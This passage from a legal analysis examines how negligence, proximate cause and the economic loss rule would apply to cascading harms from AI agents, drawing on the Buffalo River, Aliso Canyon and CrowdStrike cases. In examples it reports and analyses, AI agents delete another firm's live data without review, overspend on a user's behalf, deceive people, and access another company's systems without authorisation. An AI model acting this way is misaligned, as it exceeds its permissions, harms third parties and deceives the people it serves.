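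In *Kinsman Transit Co. v. City of Buffalo* (1968), a different Second Circuit panel rejected both claims. The trial judge had relied on a rule that negligently interfering with somebody's contracts is not a tort. The panel doubted that rule and applied ordinary negligence principles instead. It accepted that the disruption to river traffic and the expense of finding other routes or substitute goods were foreseeable, but held that the connection between the negligence and the losses was "too tenuous and remote".

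To explain the result, the Second Circuit imagined a careless driver who causes a rush-hour crash in New York's Brooklyn Battery Tunnel. The driver must pay the people injured in the crash. The judges doubted that he must also pay truckers who lose money because of the delay, or a worker who clocks in an hour late, although anyone who knows New York traffic could foresee both.

Cargill had already recovered $9,790 for flood damage to its buildings and equipment upriver, so it was compensated for the smaller of its two losses but not the larger, though both came from the same careless acts. Foreseeability cannot explain the difference, because the court treated both losses as foreseeable. The same court, the Second Circuit, again denied recovery in *American Petroleum and Transport v. City of New York* (2013), when it upheld the dismissal of a claim over another bridge that would not open.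 FreightWaves' *Up a creek* reports that the fault delayed a barge for two and a half days and cost its owner $28,828. The discussion of the Aliso Canyon gas leak covers why courts treat financial losses differently. Foreseeability matters more for losses like the patients' injuries (B), which are a kind of damage negligence law ordinarily covers.

### Victim, kind and risk

Courts limit liability with several tests, each of which depends on a word that lawyers can interpret broadly or narrowly. Under *Palsgraf*, for example, a court can define the foreseeable "victims" as everyone on the riverbank or as the owners of particular buildings. Friendly left open whether the defendants owed anything to owners of property far from the river.

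Under *The Wagon Mound*, a defendant is liable only for damage of a foreseeable "kind". This replaced a 1921 English rule that made defendants liable for all the direct consequences of their negligence, foreseeable or not. In the 1921 case, dock workers dropped a plank into a ship's hold, causing a spark and a fire that destroyed the ship, and their employer had to pay for the loss. After *The Wagon Mound*, a defendant who should have foreseen that oil would foul a dock, but not that it would catch fire, did not have to pay for the fire damage.

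But judges have not agreed on how to sort damage into kinds. In 1963 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the case of a boy burned when a paraffin lamp fell down an open manhole and exploded. The workmen who left the lamp there could have foreseen a burn but hardly an explosion. The Lords let the boy recover damages anyway, because the accident was of a type to be expected from an unattended lamp. The Privy Council had ruled in 1961 that the Sydney Harbour fire was unforeseeable. In 1966 it heard a second lawsuit about the fire, this time from the owners of ships that had burned. The evidence was different, and the judges decided that a reasonable engineer would have foreseen a slight risk of fire and guarded against it.

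The Third Restatement states its test in terms of "risk". The jury asks whether the harm came from the dangers that led it to find the defendant careless. In the Restatement's own example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot somebody, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe. Friendly had already stated much the same principle in a footnote, citing a case in which someone carelessly left unlabelled rat poison near a coffee burner. The poison exploded, but the danger that made leaving it there careless was that someone might be poisoned.

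The Restatement's test has one advantage for harms from AI because it ties the description of the danger to a precaution that the parties must argue about anyway. If the company should have had a person review each deletion, the relevant risks are those the reviewer would have been there to prevent. The lawyers can still disagree about what those risks are, but the choice of precaution limits how they can describe the danger.

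### One sentence or nine steps

In the invented cascade, a lawyer for the patients would put the danger in a sentence. An agent that can delete shared data without human review may delete something that hospitals need. The company's lawyer would tell the story more slowly:

1. The storage system develops a fault.
2. The agent decides to clear the fault by freeing space.
3. It finds a large volume that looks idle.
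4. It classifies the volume as a leftover copy.
5. It deletes the volume, and nobody reviews the deletion.
6. The volume turns out to hold another firm's live scheduling database.
7. That firm cannot restore the database overnight.
8. Hospitals that rely on it postpone operations.
9. Some patients get worse while they wait.

Every step makes the whole sequence less likely. If the first step had an even chance of happening, and each later step had an even chance of following the one before it, the probability of the whole sequence would be 1 in 512. Yet over thousands of maintenance jobs, such an agent may be almost certain to delete something important eventually. A court cannot tell from the evidence which of these probabilities to use.

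According to Abungu's summary, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants courts to decide proximate cause by the general type of risk, even if the developer could not have predicted the specific harm. Herbosch takes much the same approach, testing whether the category of harm was foreseeable. The argument for both is that nobody can list in advance all the ways a learning system will fail. If courts required specific foresight, developers would escape liability for the failures most characteristic of their technology.

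Moore's objection applies if the category is as broad as "agents may cause harm", because every harm then falls inside it and proximate cause limits nothing. The categories therefore have to be narrower. For example, "injury to people who depend on data the agent can delete" would cover the patients but exclude a driver who crashes while listening to news of the outage.

Abungu would relax foreseeability earlier, when the judge decides duty. Oregon's courts already presume, in effect, that harm is foreseeable. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska do the same but let strong policy reasons defeat the presumption, which Abungu would allow only in extraordinary situations, such as a serious threat to national security. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, so a plaintiff may have to prove foreseeability in detail before the case reaches a jury. Abungu thinks courts like these should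 instead ask whether the broad category of harm was foreseeable. He reports that Kentucky's courts made that change largely because judges had been too ready to end cases in defendants' favour.

Abungu would leave proximate cause alone, because he thinks developers should keep a fair chance to show that a specific injury was unforeseeable and because juries have dealt with complicated science before. The patients would get past the judge, but the company's lawyer could then use the nine steps to argue to the jury that their injuries were unforeseeable. Abungu believes that the existing rules on proximate cause do not weigh against plaintiffs. But he also notes that plaintiffs can lose on proximate cause when the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, and a defendant would describe almost any cascade that way. His proposal would work better for patients if courts combined it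 with Weil's.

Two other tort scholars, Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, doubt that relaxing the foreseeability requirement would make anyone more careful, because people cannot take precautions against harm they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that developers could still take general precautions, such as using models whose workings are easier to understand. This seems right. A simpler precaution for the maintenance agent would be to require a person to approve every deletion of shared data, which would protect even against mistakes nobody has thought of yet.

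### When nobody can say what the developer did wrong

Ramakrishnan addresses a different obstacle, proving breach. Product liability already has a malfunction doctrine. If the brakes of a new car fail on an empty road, the driver can often get to a jury without identifying the defect, because new brakes do not normally fail unless they are defective. Ramakrishnan would bring a similar doctrine into negligence. It would apply when a model does something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly falls short of what people may legitimately expect of a safe system. The plaintiff could then reach the jury with no further evidence that the developer was careless.

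Deleting another firm's live database probably qualifies. The patients would not have to find out which test the company skipped, or hire experts to explain what a better company would have done. They would still have to prove proximate cause, and the doctrine fits awkwardly with the Restatement's test because jurors who have not identified a careless decision cannot easily go back to their reasons for calling it careless. They would have to start from the malfunction and ask what harm people would expect when an agent destroys data it should have left alone. Because that describes the danger in fairly general terms, the doctrine might also help patients with foreseeability, although Ramakrishnan proposes it for breach.

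### Who among several parties is at fault?

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that alignment failures may be foreseeable as a class, and that this helps to show that somebody owed a duty of care. But foreseeability of this kind does not show how to divide the blame when a user, a developer and others all contributed to the harm. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Anyone could have foreseen in general that such an agent might overspend, but that does not settle whether the user or the company behind the agent should pay.

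Yao would look for the answer in the interaction log, a complete record of instructions, tool calls and approvals. A court would find the harmful step in the log and check whether it served the user's goal and stayed within the user's permissions. It would also check whether the agent had asked for confirmation before doing anything irreversible or anything that affected other people. If the log was missing, the court could hold that against whoever controlled it. Such records are easy to lose. OpenAI erased the agents' message board when it rebuilt its software service in July.

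The maintenance agent's log would show that the deletion served the agent's goal and was within its permissions, but also that it was irreversible, affected other firms, and went ahead without confirmation. Yao would blame the developer or operator that left out the confirmation step. In the invented example, one company was both developer and operator, so the log would do little to divide fault. The database owner might also be at fault if it had no usable backup, and so might the hospitals if they had no paper schedule, but the agent's log would show neither failure. Yao is right that general foreseeability doesn't settle how to divide fault, but a log can help with that only near the start of a cascade.

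Maritime law at the time split damages equally among the parties at fault, so the Buffalo judges held the city, Kinsman and Continental liable for a third each. Most states now let juries divide fault by percentage. If a jury put 70 percent of the fault on the AI company, 20 percent on the database owner and 10 percent on the hospitals, the company's share of the patients' $6 million would be $4.2 million. Herbosch would let victims who never chose to deal with an AI system claim against both its developer and the firm that deployed it. The more the deploying firm knew about the system's limits, the larger its share would be.

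### The patients and the delayed doctor

Friendly's opinion otherwise helps the patients most, but it also contains the most awkward passage for them. He wrote that if the loss of the bridge had delayed a doctor and a patient had died, few judges would have made any of the defendants pay. Loss B is also a delay in medical care after the failure of something many people relied on, so a company's lawyer would certainly quote the passage.

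A good reply is that the two cases involve different dangers. Those on the Buffalo River were moving water, ice and two heavy ships, none of which would have touched the doctor's patient. Deleting a database does harm mainly by depriving people of the information in it, so this deprivation is a large part of what makes a careless deletion careless. Under the Restatement's test, the patients' injuries would then fall within the risk as long as hospitals were among the users a reasonable company would have had in mind.

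The case would probably depend on what the company knew about its customers. If its contracts or sales material mentioned hospitals, the patients would have a strong argument under any of the tests. If the company reasonably believed that the system held only old marketing files, the patients would probably lose. For comparison, Abungu imagines a hospital's scheduling agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. Both the victim and the kind of harm are foreseeable there, because the agent's job is to decide who waits for surgery.

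Even if harm to the patients was foreseeable, they could lose if the judge decided, for policy reasons, that the defendant owed them no duty. New York's highest court ruled this way against a man injured during a blackout.

### Do published incidents make later harm easier to foresee?

In their defense, Kinsman and Continental said that no ship had broken loose in the river after an ice jam since the *Anna C. Minch* in 1916, and that the court had cleared that ship. Friendly replied that currents and ice of this sort had occurred for years. The court had cleared the *Minch* because it had taken all reasonable precautions against them, so the case counted against defendants who had not taken such precautions.

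Similar accidents had happened elsewhere. Richards (1907), in *The William E. Reis*, described a steamship that broke loose in Cleveland during a thaw on January 22, 1904, 55 years before the Buffalo disaster. The steamship damaged a barge and then struck another steamer, which drifted off and set another ship loose. After that decision was published, a shipowner could hardly call a chain of drifting ships unimaginable.

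AI incident reports should work in the same way. Once a developer has published an account of an agent deleting live data, other companies will find it hard to argue that nobody would have thought of the danger. Test results may have a similar effect. Ramakrishnan argues that fraud by an agent is "readily foreseeable" because researchers have already seen advanced models deceive people in tests. In 2023, New York's highest court used similar reasoning about a human when it let a claim go ahead against an investment bank whose employee had committed fraud, because the bank knew or should have known from his past behaviour that he might.

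Incident reports also affect breach, because they raise the probability of loss that a reasonable company would assume in the Carroll Towing formula. If the foreseeable loss is $100 million and that probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the formula requires the company to spend up to $100,000 on precautions instead of up to $10,000.

However, the reports have to resemble the later accident, which reopens the argument about how to describe the harm. American courts generally admit evidence of earlier accidents only if they were similar enough, though they are less strict when the evidence is offered only to show that the defendant had warning. The company behind the maintenance agent would say that the Hugging Face attack was a deliberate break-in and has nothing to do with mistaking live data for an old copy. At that level of detail, the company is right. The patients' lawyer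 would answer that in both cases an agent did something harmful to another firm's data without approval.

Developers may respond by publishing less. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages them from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society depends heavily on them to find those risks. If a developer keeps an incident secret, plaintiffs' lawyers can still use it against that developer if they discover it, but other firms can't learn from it. A published report can be used as evidence against the whole industry, including the developer that published it. California now requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but those reports will make later harms more foreseeable to other companies only if the state publishes enough detail to show what went wrong.

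## The Aliso Canyon gas leak: lost income without physical damage

In the Buffalo case, Cargill could not recover the cost of replacing its stranded wheat, even though the court thought such losses foreseeable. Fifty years later, hundreds of businesses near Los Angeles sued over a gas leak that had driven their customers away, and they lost for much the same reason. Their losses closely resemble loss D in the invented cascade, the $45 million in income that suppliers and hourly staff lose.

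### The leak and the missing customers

Southern California Gas Company stores natural gas at Aliso Canyon, in a former oil reservoir beside Porter Ranch, a suburb of about 30,000 people. In October 2015 one of the wells ruptured. The leak lasted four months and released 55 tons of gas an hour at its peak. Residents had headaches and trouble breathing, and schoolchildren had nosebleeds. The county health department told the company to offer relocation to everyone within five miles, and the company later extended the offer farther. About 15,000 people moved away.

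A consultant to the state's utility regulator later attributed the leak to a corroded well casing. The company had not followed up in detail on more than sixty earlier casing leaks, as Nockleby recounts in *When Losses Are Too Big* (2020).

Local businesses suffered because their customers had left. Enrolment at a martial arts school collapsed, a building contractor's trade fell by a quarter, and a mortgage lender's clients backed out. Public Justice's *Southern California Gas Company v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County*, a page by the businesses' lawyers, puts the number of affected businesses at more than 400. The businesses named in the suit sought only their lost income and claimed no injury or property damage.

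The trial judge let the case go ahead, reasoning that companies that do not pay the full cost of their accidents will spend too little on preventing them. An appeal court disagreed, and the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld its decision. Justice Cuéllar (2019), in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, assumed that everything the businesses alleged was true but held that the company owed them no duty to protect their income, so no jury would decide whether it had been careless.

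### From a dropped propeller to a Manhattan tower

American courts usually trace this rule to Holmes (1927), in *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint*. Flint and others had chartered a steamship, the *Bjornefjord*, which went into dry dock for a new propeller. According to Quimbee's case summary for law students, a dock employee carelessly dropped the propeller, and the charterers lost the use of the ship for two weeks while they waited for a replacement. They won in both lower courts, but Holmes, writing for the US Supreme Court, ruled against them. He wrote that the law does not "spread its protection so far" as to make someone who damages property liable to a person who merely had a contract with its owner.

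Most courts have read Holmes broadly, although his words could be limited to interference with contracts, the rule that the second Buffalo panel doubted in 1968. As the First Circuit (1994) put it, maritime law gives no compensation for purely economic loss unless the accident physically damaged something in which the claimant had a property interest. *An Introduction to Non-Statutory Economic Loss Claims* (Dobbs 2006) calls this the stranger rule because the parties have no contract or other relationship. Parties linked by contract face a separate form of the economic loss rule, which matters more in the CrowdStrike outage.

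The best-known modern defence of the stranger rule came from the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Louisiana ex rel. Guste v. M/V Testbank* (1985). Two ships collided in a channel near the mouth of the Mississippi, and one spilled 12 tons of a toxic chemical. The spill led to the suspension of fishing and other maritime activity across 400 square miles. Boat-rental firms, bait shops and seafood restaurants sued. The full court refused any recovery without physical damage to the claimant's own property, according to ELR's digest of the case for environmental lawyers. The majority complained that critics of this requirement had "no rule or principle to substitute".

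New York's highest court reached the same result for an accident on land in *532 Madison Avenue* (2001). Part of a 39-storey office tower had collapsed, closing more than a dozen blocks of midtown Manhattan for several weeks. Shops that customers could not reach sued for their lost income. The court refused to make a landowner responsible for a whole neighbourhood's financial losses, and limited the duty to people who had suffered injury or property damage.

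Courts have rejected claims by employees as well as shopkeepers. Cuéllar cites decisions from Connecticut and Washington, D.C., against workers who lost wages when an explosion or a flood closed their workplaces. A California court had ruled the same way in 1975, after an explosion destroyed a factory. To recover, the hourly staff in loss D would have to explain why courts should treat wages lost because of a deleted database differently.

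### Why foreseeable losses went unpaid

California courts presume a duty of care where the harm is bodily injury or property damage, but not where the only harm is lost money. Cuéllar accepted that the losses in Porter Ranch were foreseeable. But he repeated an older remark that on "clear judicial days" courts "can foresee forever", and thought foreseeability was useless for limiting liability for purely financial losses.

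Dobbs's main worry was that liability would have no stopping point. A badly driven car hurts only the people near it, but a loss of income passes from one person to the next. He imagines someone who loses money because of another person's carelessness and cannot pay a credit card bill. The card company raises its rates, and other cardholders then buy fewer hamburgers. Anyone could foresee each step, so a court that relied on foreseeability would have no obvious reason to reject the hamburger seller's claim.

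The businesses had proposed limiting recovery to the five-mile relocation zone. Cuéllar asked why a shop 4.9 miles from the leak should recover when one 5.1 miles away could not. He also asked about a firm ten miles away that supplied shops in Porter Ranch, and about employees who worked inside the zone but lived outside it. The claims also had no end date, because the businesses said that trade would never return to normal while the storage facility stayed open. The court could have limited recovery to firms that had closed, but this would have encouraged firms to close when they might have kept trading.

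The questions about distance are less damaging than they look, because requiring physical damage is arbitrary too. Cuéllar admits that someone with a slight injury can sue while someone who has lost a livelihood cannot. His better argument is that a gas company that owed lost profits to every business in an evacuation zone would have a reason to keep the zone small, perhaps by lobbying officials or withholding data about the leak. Similarly, if courts let every firm that an AI developer had warned recover its lost income, the developer would have a reason to warn fewer firms. Even without such a rule, OpenAI took about a month to tell Services Australia about a breach that its security team had already documented.

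Another reason is insurance. The *Testbank* majority reasoned that a bait shop knows roughly what it earns and can insure that amount fairly cheaply. A shipowner cannot predict the combined losses of every business that a spill might affect, and an insurer would struggle to price that cover. Some victims can also protect themselves by contract. A charterer, for example, can make the shipowner promise compensation if the ship is not ready. But Cuéllar conceded that many existing business-interruption policies might not cover losses like those in Porter Ranch. He suggested that insurers might respond to his decision by offering better policies, but he gave no evidence that such policies exist.

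Courts also fear that a moment's carelessness could lead to liability far out of proportion to the fault, and that this threat could make people give up useful activities. This concern is persuasive for a driver who blocks a tunnel, but Nockleby argues that it is much less so for a company that may have been grossly negligent for years. He is not neutral, since he helped organise a brief by law professors in the case, but his distinction is fair.

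Cuéllar answered that the gas company was still paying heavily. The company told the court that about 50,000 claimants had alleged property damage in other lawsuits, that it had spent about $450 million on remedial measures, and that it had agreed to pay local authorities $120 million. With that much at stake, it had reason to be careful even if it owed the shops nothing. In the invented cascade, by contrast, the database owner's loss (A) and the patients' injuries (B) come to only $10 million of the $100 million total, so the claims that fit the traditional rules would give the AI company far less reason to be careful.

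Cuéllar did not pretend to like the result. He called the rule "only the least-worst rule out there".

### The Restatement's position

The American Law Institute devotes a separate part of its Third Restatement to economic harm, which recognises no general duty to avoid causing economic loss unintentionally. Farnsworth, who led the drafting, explains the reasoning in *The Economic Loss Rule*. He rejects the idea that money matters less than physical safety, since a ruinous financial loss can be far graver than a small injury. In his account, a claimant must point to a specific ground for the duty, and a judge facing a new kind of case should start out agnostic rather than presume that the claim fails.

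Courts already let clients sue their lawyers and accountants for careless work. They also allow claims by people who reasonably rely on something the defendant produced for that purpose, such as investors who receive an auditor's report. But under the Restatement, nobody can recover in tort for economic loss that results from injury to another person or damage to another person's property. This rule bars the claims of the charterers in *Robins* and the shops near the Manhattan tower.

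Farnsworth admits that courts apply this part of the law very rigidly. They don't examine whether each claim really threatens endless liability, because they have not found a principled way to separate the claims that do from those that don't. He highly values rules that a lawyer can explain in five minutes. He also points out that a better-placed plaintiff, such as the owner of a wrecked bridge, can often sue, which gives people a reason to take care. Hugging Face had the best claim against OpenAI and has not sued, so the stranger rule may leave nobody to provide that incentive when an AI developer's direct victim is also its business partner.

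Whether data counts as property is unsettled, and under the Restatement the answer affects how a court would treat the suppliers' claims over the deleted database in loss D. If data is property, the suppliers lost income because someone else's property was damaged, and the fixed rule bars their claims. If it is not, the fixed rule does not apply, and a judge following Farnsworth would have to weigh the reasons behind it. The AI company would therefore be in the odd position of wanting to argue that data is property when the suppliers sue, but not when the database owner sues. The suppliers would probably lose either way, because their claims raise the same fear of endless liability, but if data is not property, a judge would have to consider those claims before rejecting them.

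### Courts that have let some strangers recover

The main American decision on the other side is *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), from the New Jersey Supreme Court. A railway fire closed a terminal at Newark airport for twelve hours, and an airline based there sued for its lost income. The court let the claim proceed, holding that a defendant owes a duty to an identifiable class of people if it knows, or has reason to know, that its conduct is likely to harm them financially. This requires more than ordinary foreseeability, since the defendant must have been able to predict what sort of people or firms would be in the class, how certain they were to be there, roughly how many there were, and what kind of income they stood to lose.

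That test easily covers an airline next to a railway line but not a passing motorist. But other courts have rarely followed New Jersey. Cuéllar quotes a scholar who calls the decision "a lonely outpost", and he feared that deciding each case on its facts would produce inconsistent results. California's courts had tried that approach with claims for emotional distress and abandoned it.

California makes its own exception when the parties have a "special relationship." In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant's landlord hired a contractor to renovate the premises, and the contractor finished late. The court held that the restaurant could recover its lost income even though it had no contract with him. The renovation was meant to benefit the restaurant, which limited who could bring such a claim. The businesses in Porter Ranch conceded that their only connection with the gas company was that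 they were near it.

Dobbs also says the stranger rule should not block claims where a single loss moves from one person to another, as when an insurer pays to repair a bridge and then claims the money from the driver who hit it. The driver still pays only once. An insurer that covered the database owner's $4 million could use this argument, but the suppliers could not, because their lost sales are a different loss from the owner's repair bill.

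Judge John Minor Wisdom, dissenting with several colleagues in *Testbank*, would have applied the ordinary tests of foreseeability and proximate cause instead of the rule from *Robins*. Casebriefs' *State of Louisiana ex rel. Guste v. M/V Testbank* reports his view that the rule no longer fitted modern tort law and was unjust to innocent victims. The 1968 ruling against Cargill gives his approach some support because it relied on ordinary negligence principles, but its finding that the losses were too remote would not help a lawyer predict the next case.

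Some legal systems have no general bar on claims for purely financial loss. The French Civil Code makes people liable for damage caused by their fault, whether to body, property or income, and French courts limit claims mainly by requiring the loss to be certain and direct. In 1965 France's highest civil court let Marseille's bus operator recover the fares it lost when a careless driver's accident blocked its route. American judges have used almost the same accident, set in a tunnel, as a hypothetical example of a claim that should obviously fail.

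### Who in loss D could recover?

Suppose 100,000 hourly workers each lose $200 in wages, for a total of $20 million, and suppliers lose the other $25 million. In most states, neither group would recover anything in negligence. A dairy might argue that it had suffered property damage if its milk spoiled because of a cancelled delivery, but not if it merely sold less milk.

*J'Aire* would not help these employees either, because the storage company runs its system for the firms that rent space on it, and the employees work for those firms' customers. Earlier in 2019, the California Supreme Court had refused to let an employee sue the payroll company ADP over miscalculated wages. An employee is much closer to the company that calculates her pay than to a company that stores her employer's shift schedule.

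The workers would have a chance of recovering in New Jersey, where the test is what the defendant knew or had reason to know. The database's owner could have counted the workers, since the database listed their names and shifts, but the defendant is the company that ran the maintenance agent. If that company's records described the customer as a scheduling service for shops, it had reason to know that shop workers depended on the data. Regular suppliers whose deliveries appeared in the database might also qualify. A supplier's own suppliers would not, because nothing in the database identified them.

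A company that sells a general-purpose agent would find it much harder to identify a class in advance, because its customers may connect the agent to a hospital's systems or to a personal photo collection. The company could predict only that somebody will depend on whatever the agent can reach, so the class would be foreseeable but not identifiable. The New Jersey test would therefore put more liability on companies that run agents on known systems than on those that build them. That seems reasonable for a mistake in one deployment, but not when the same design flaw causes failures across many deployments.

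Computer records might also weaken Cuéllar's objections about space and time. He expressly left open whether those problems exist "in cyberspace", and cited a 2018 case in which Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue their employer for financial losses after thieves stole their data. A court could use access logs to determine which accounts lost service and exactly when it came back, and so draw a sharper line than a five-mile radius. That line would mostly help customers with accounts, though, and the workers and suppliers in loss D had no accounts.

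The insurance argument also applies poorly to loss D. Hardly anyone would buy a policy against losing one $200 shift, and selling it would probably cost more than it was worth. A supplier could insure its income, but business-interruption policies often require physical damage, and a policy that covers failures at named technology providers doesn't help a firm that doesn't know the database exists. A failure in a shared system can also affect thousands of policyholders on the same day, which makes the risk harder for an insurer to spread.

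Many workers could absorb a $200 loss even without insurance. The larger concern is deterrence, since the company can ignore a $20 million cost when nobody has a claim worth bringing. Dobbs notes a possible reply to the fear of endless lawsuits, which is that people with small losses will not sue unless they can sue together. A class action would combine 100,000 claims too small to bring alone into one large claim, with a list of claimants and a known number of missed shifts. The workers therefore seem to have a stronger case for recovery than the suppliers, whose losses lead to further losses with no such list.

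### When an agent does what would be a crime for a person

The stranger rule also bars the defrauded customer's claim in Ramakrishnan's example of an AI sales agent. He compares the agent's careless developer to a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts repeating share tips. If a listener buys shares on one of those tips and loses money, the trader owes nothing, even if the loss was foreseeable. Existing negligence law treats the developer the same way, although most people would think a fraudulent AI agent very different from a parrot.

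Ramakrishnan would keep the rule but proposes a narrow duty for AI developers. They would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. He thinks a general duty to avoid enabling fraud would go too far, because it could make a programming teacher liable when a student takes up online crime. Under his narrower duty, someone defrauded by an AI sales agent could recover the lost money, but would still have to show that the developer had been careless.

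He gives several reasons for singling out developers. Many have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating partly because of those promises. People who deal with an agent depend on the developer's care and can do little to check it. The developer also created both the agent and its tendency to deceive, whereas an employer only hires a dishonest employee. Even an employer may owe a duty, as in the New York investment bank case, where a dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely economic.

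The proposal largely avoids endless liability for fraud because the victims are people who reasonably believed the agent's deception. Ramakrishnan is less sure about including victims whose belief was unreasonable, partly because doing so could make liability too broad.

The same approach might help Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that repeatedly gets into someone's online database, damages nothing, and leaves the owner to pay for an investigation and better defences. A court could define the developer's duty by borrowing from the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits various kinds of unauthorised access to computers. The owner could then recover those costs even if copied data did not count as damaged property. In Hugging Face's case, the court would have to apply the duty to agents that escaped from a developer, since OpenAI never released them.

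The proposed duty would not help the workers and suppliers in loss D. A technician who deleted the wrong volume by mistake would be careless but would not have committed a crime, so the maintenance agent's error falls outside the duty. Even if the agent had knowingly deleted a live database, the obvious victim would be the database owner, and the workers and suppliers would still be third parties whose income depended on someone else's data.

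## The CrowdStrike outage: software failure and the limits set by contract

The suppliers and workers in loss D had no contract with the company whose agent deleted the database. Customers who do have a contract with the wrongdoer can usually claim only up to a cap set by that contract. The best-known recent dispute over such a cap concerns CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company. In July 2024, an ordinary programming error in one of its updates crashed millions of computers and set off a cascade much like the hypothetical one.

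### One update, eight million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. It runs deep inside Microsoft's Windows operating system, so a failure in Falcon can crash the whole computer. At 12:09 a.m. New York time on July 19, CrowdStrike sent out an update that made Falcon try to read memory outside its permitted range. According to *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*, an online encyclopedia article on the litigation, the company withdrew the update 78 minutes later. The withdrawal didn't fix computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand.

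KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that more than 8 million computers crashed. They belonged to airlines, banks, emergency services, shops and others. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found signs of disruption at more than 750 American hospitals. On the first day, airlines delayed up to 46,000 flights and cancelled over 5,100, according to the passengers' complaint quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*. Delta Air Lines was hit hardest, cancelling about 7,000 flights over five days.

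The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost America's 500 largest companies $5.4 billion, according to Gizmodo. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that, which would leave those companies with at least $4.3 billion of uninsured losses. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) puts the cost of the whole outage at about $10 billion.

Even insured firms have had disputes over recovering their losses. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that seven insurers paid their shares of United's losses and that the airline is suing the eighth for $5 million. Homesite argues that third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. An insurer that pays can often take over the customer's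 claim against the wrongdoer, but any liability cap in the customer's contract also binds the insurer.

### Delta's claims, one by one

Delta Air Lines (2024) sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October. Delta estimated that it lost $550 million and saved $50 million on fuel. Its complaint has nine counts, two of which only ask for lawyers' fees and punitive damages. Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on CrowdStrike's motion to dismiss on May 16, 2025. At that stage a Georgia judge takes the allegations as true and may dismiss a claim only if it is certain to fail, so the surviving claims are still unproved.

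The most important surviving claim is for gross negligence, an extreme lack of care. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. Ellerbe thought this was enough for the claim to proceed, and noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong".

She also let Delta pursue a claim for computer trespass under a Georgia statute. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* explains that Delta had chosen not to receive automatic updates, so Delta says CrowdStrike had no permission to install this one. The claim requires a knowing intrusion, as does the California law in the nonprofit's case against OpenAI. Delta has a stronger case on this point than the nonprofit because CrowdStrike meant to send the update, even if it did not mean to crash anything, whereas OpenAI learned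 only afterwards that its agents had been inside Hugging Face.

Delta's fraud claim survived in part. Ellerbe dismissed the part based on CrowdStrike's statements before June 30, 2022, when the companies' contract took effect, but Delta can still try to prove that CrowdStrike falsely promised not to put an "unauthorized back door" into its systems. Delta had already withdrawn its claims for a defective product and for unfair business practices. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* treats both as defeats in court, which makes the ruling look worse for Delta than it was. The other two counts, breach of contract and interference with Delta's property, attracted less attention.

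### Why the economic loss rule did not end the case

CrowdStrike argued that Delta's complaint was really about a badly performed contract, and that the economic loss rule therefore barred the tort claims. This form of the rule exists because a buyer and a seller have had a chance to agree on who bears which risk, and a tort claim would let the buyer escape that agreement. In Porter Ranch, the court rejected the businesses' claims for a different reason, the fear of endless liability.

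The leading case is *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Companies that had chartered four oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines for repair costs and lost income after the turbines broke down. The US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer has no duty in tort to stop a commercial product from damaging itself. When a product fails to work, the buyer hasn't received what it bargained for. Contract law suits such disputes because the parties "may set the terms of their own agreements", as the court said in a passage Musser quotes. A buyer who wants more protection can pay a higher price for a better warranty.

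Ellerbe had little sympathy for Delta's attempts to get around this rule. She wrote that Delta and CrowdStrike were sophisticated businesses and that if they had wanted to avoid the rule, "they could have clearly done so". She also thought one of Delta's arguments would "eviscerate" the rule.

Yet the gross negligence and trespass claims went ahead, because the rule has an exception for duties that the law imposes whether or not the parties have a contract. In 2014 the Texas Supreme Court let a homeowner sue a plumber whose faulty pipes had flooded the house. The plumber's contract covered the quality of his work, but he also had a separate duty not to flood other people's houses. Georgia recognises the exception too, and computer trespass fits it easily because the statute forbids suppliers and strangers alike to tamper with somebody's computer. Gross negligence fits less well, because careless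 testing looks like bad performance of the contract unless CrowdStrike also owed Delta a duty of care outside it.

States differ considerably in how they apply the economic loss rule. Florida's highest court confined it to product liability in 2013. A federal judge hearing claims over a data breach at Target found that the rule did not clearly bar the suit in six of the eleven states he examined. A customer harmed by a software failure can therefore have a tort claim in one state but only a contract claim in another.

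### The cap

Winning in tort would be worth little to Delta if the contract still limited its damages. According to the encyclopedia article, the contract caps each side's liability at twice what Delta paid for the subscription period in question, and a separate clause bars any claim for lost revenue, profits or goodwill. Neither limit applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, told CRN he was confident the contract would cap Delta's remaining claims "in the single-digit-millions of dollars". With a cap of $5 million, Delta would recover one percent of the $500 million it claims. The cap would hold only if Delta failed to prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct, though Transportation Today treats the outcome as more or less settled.

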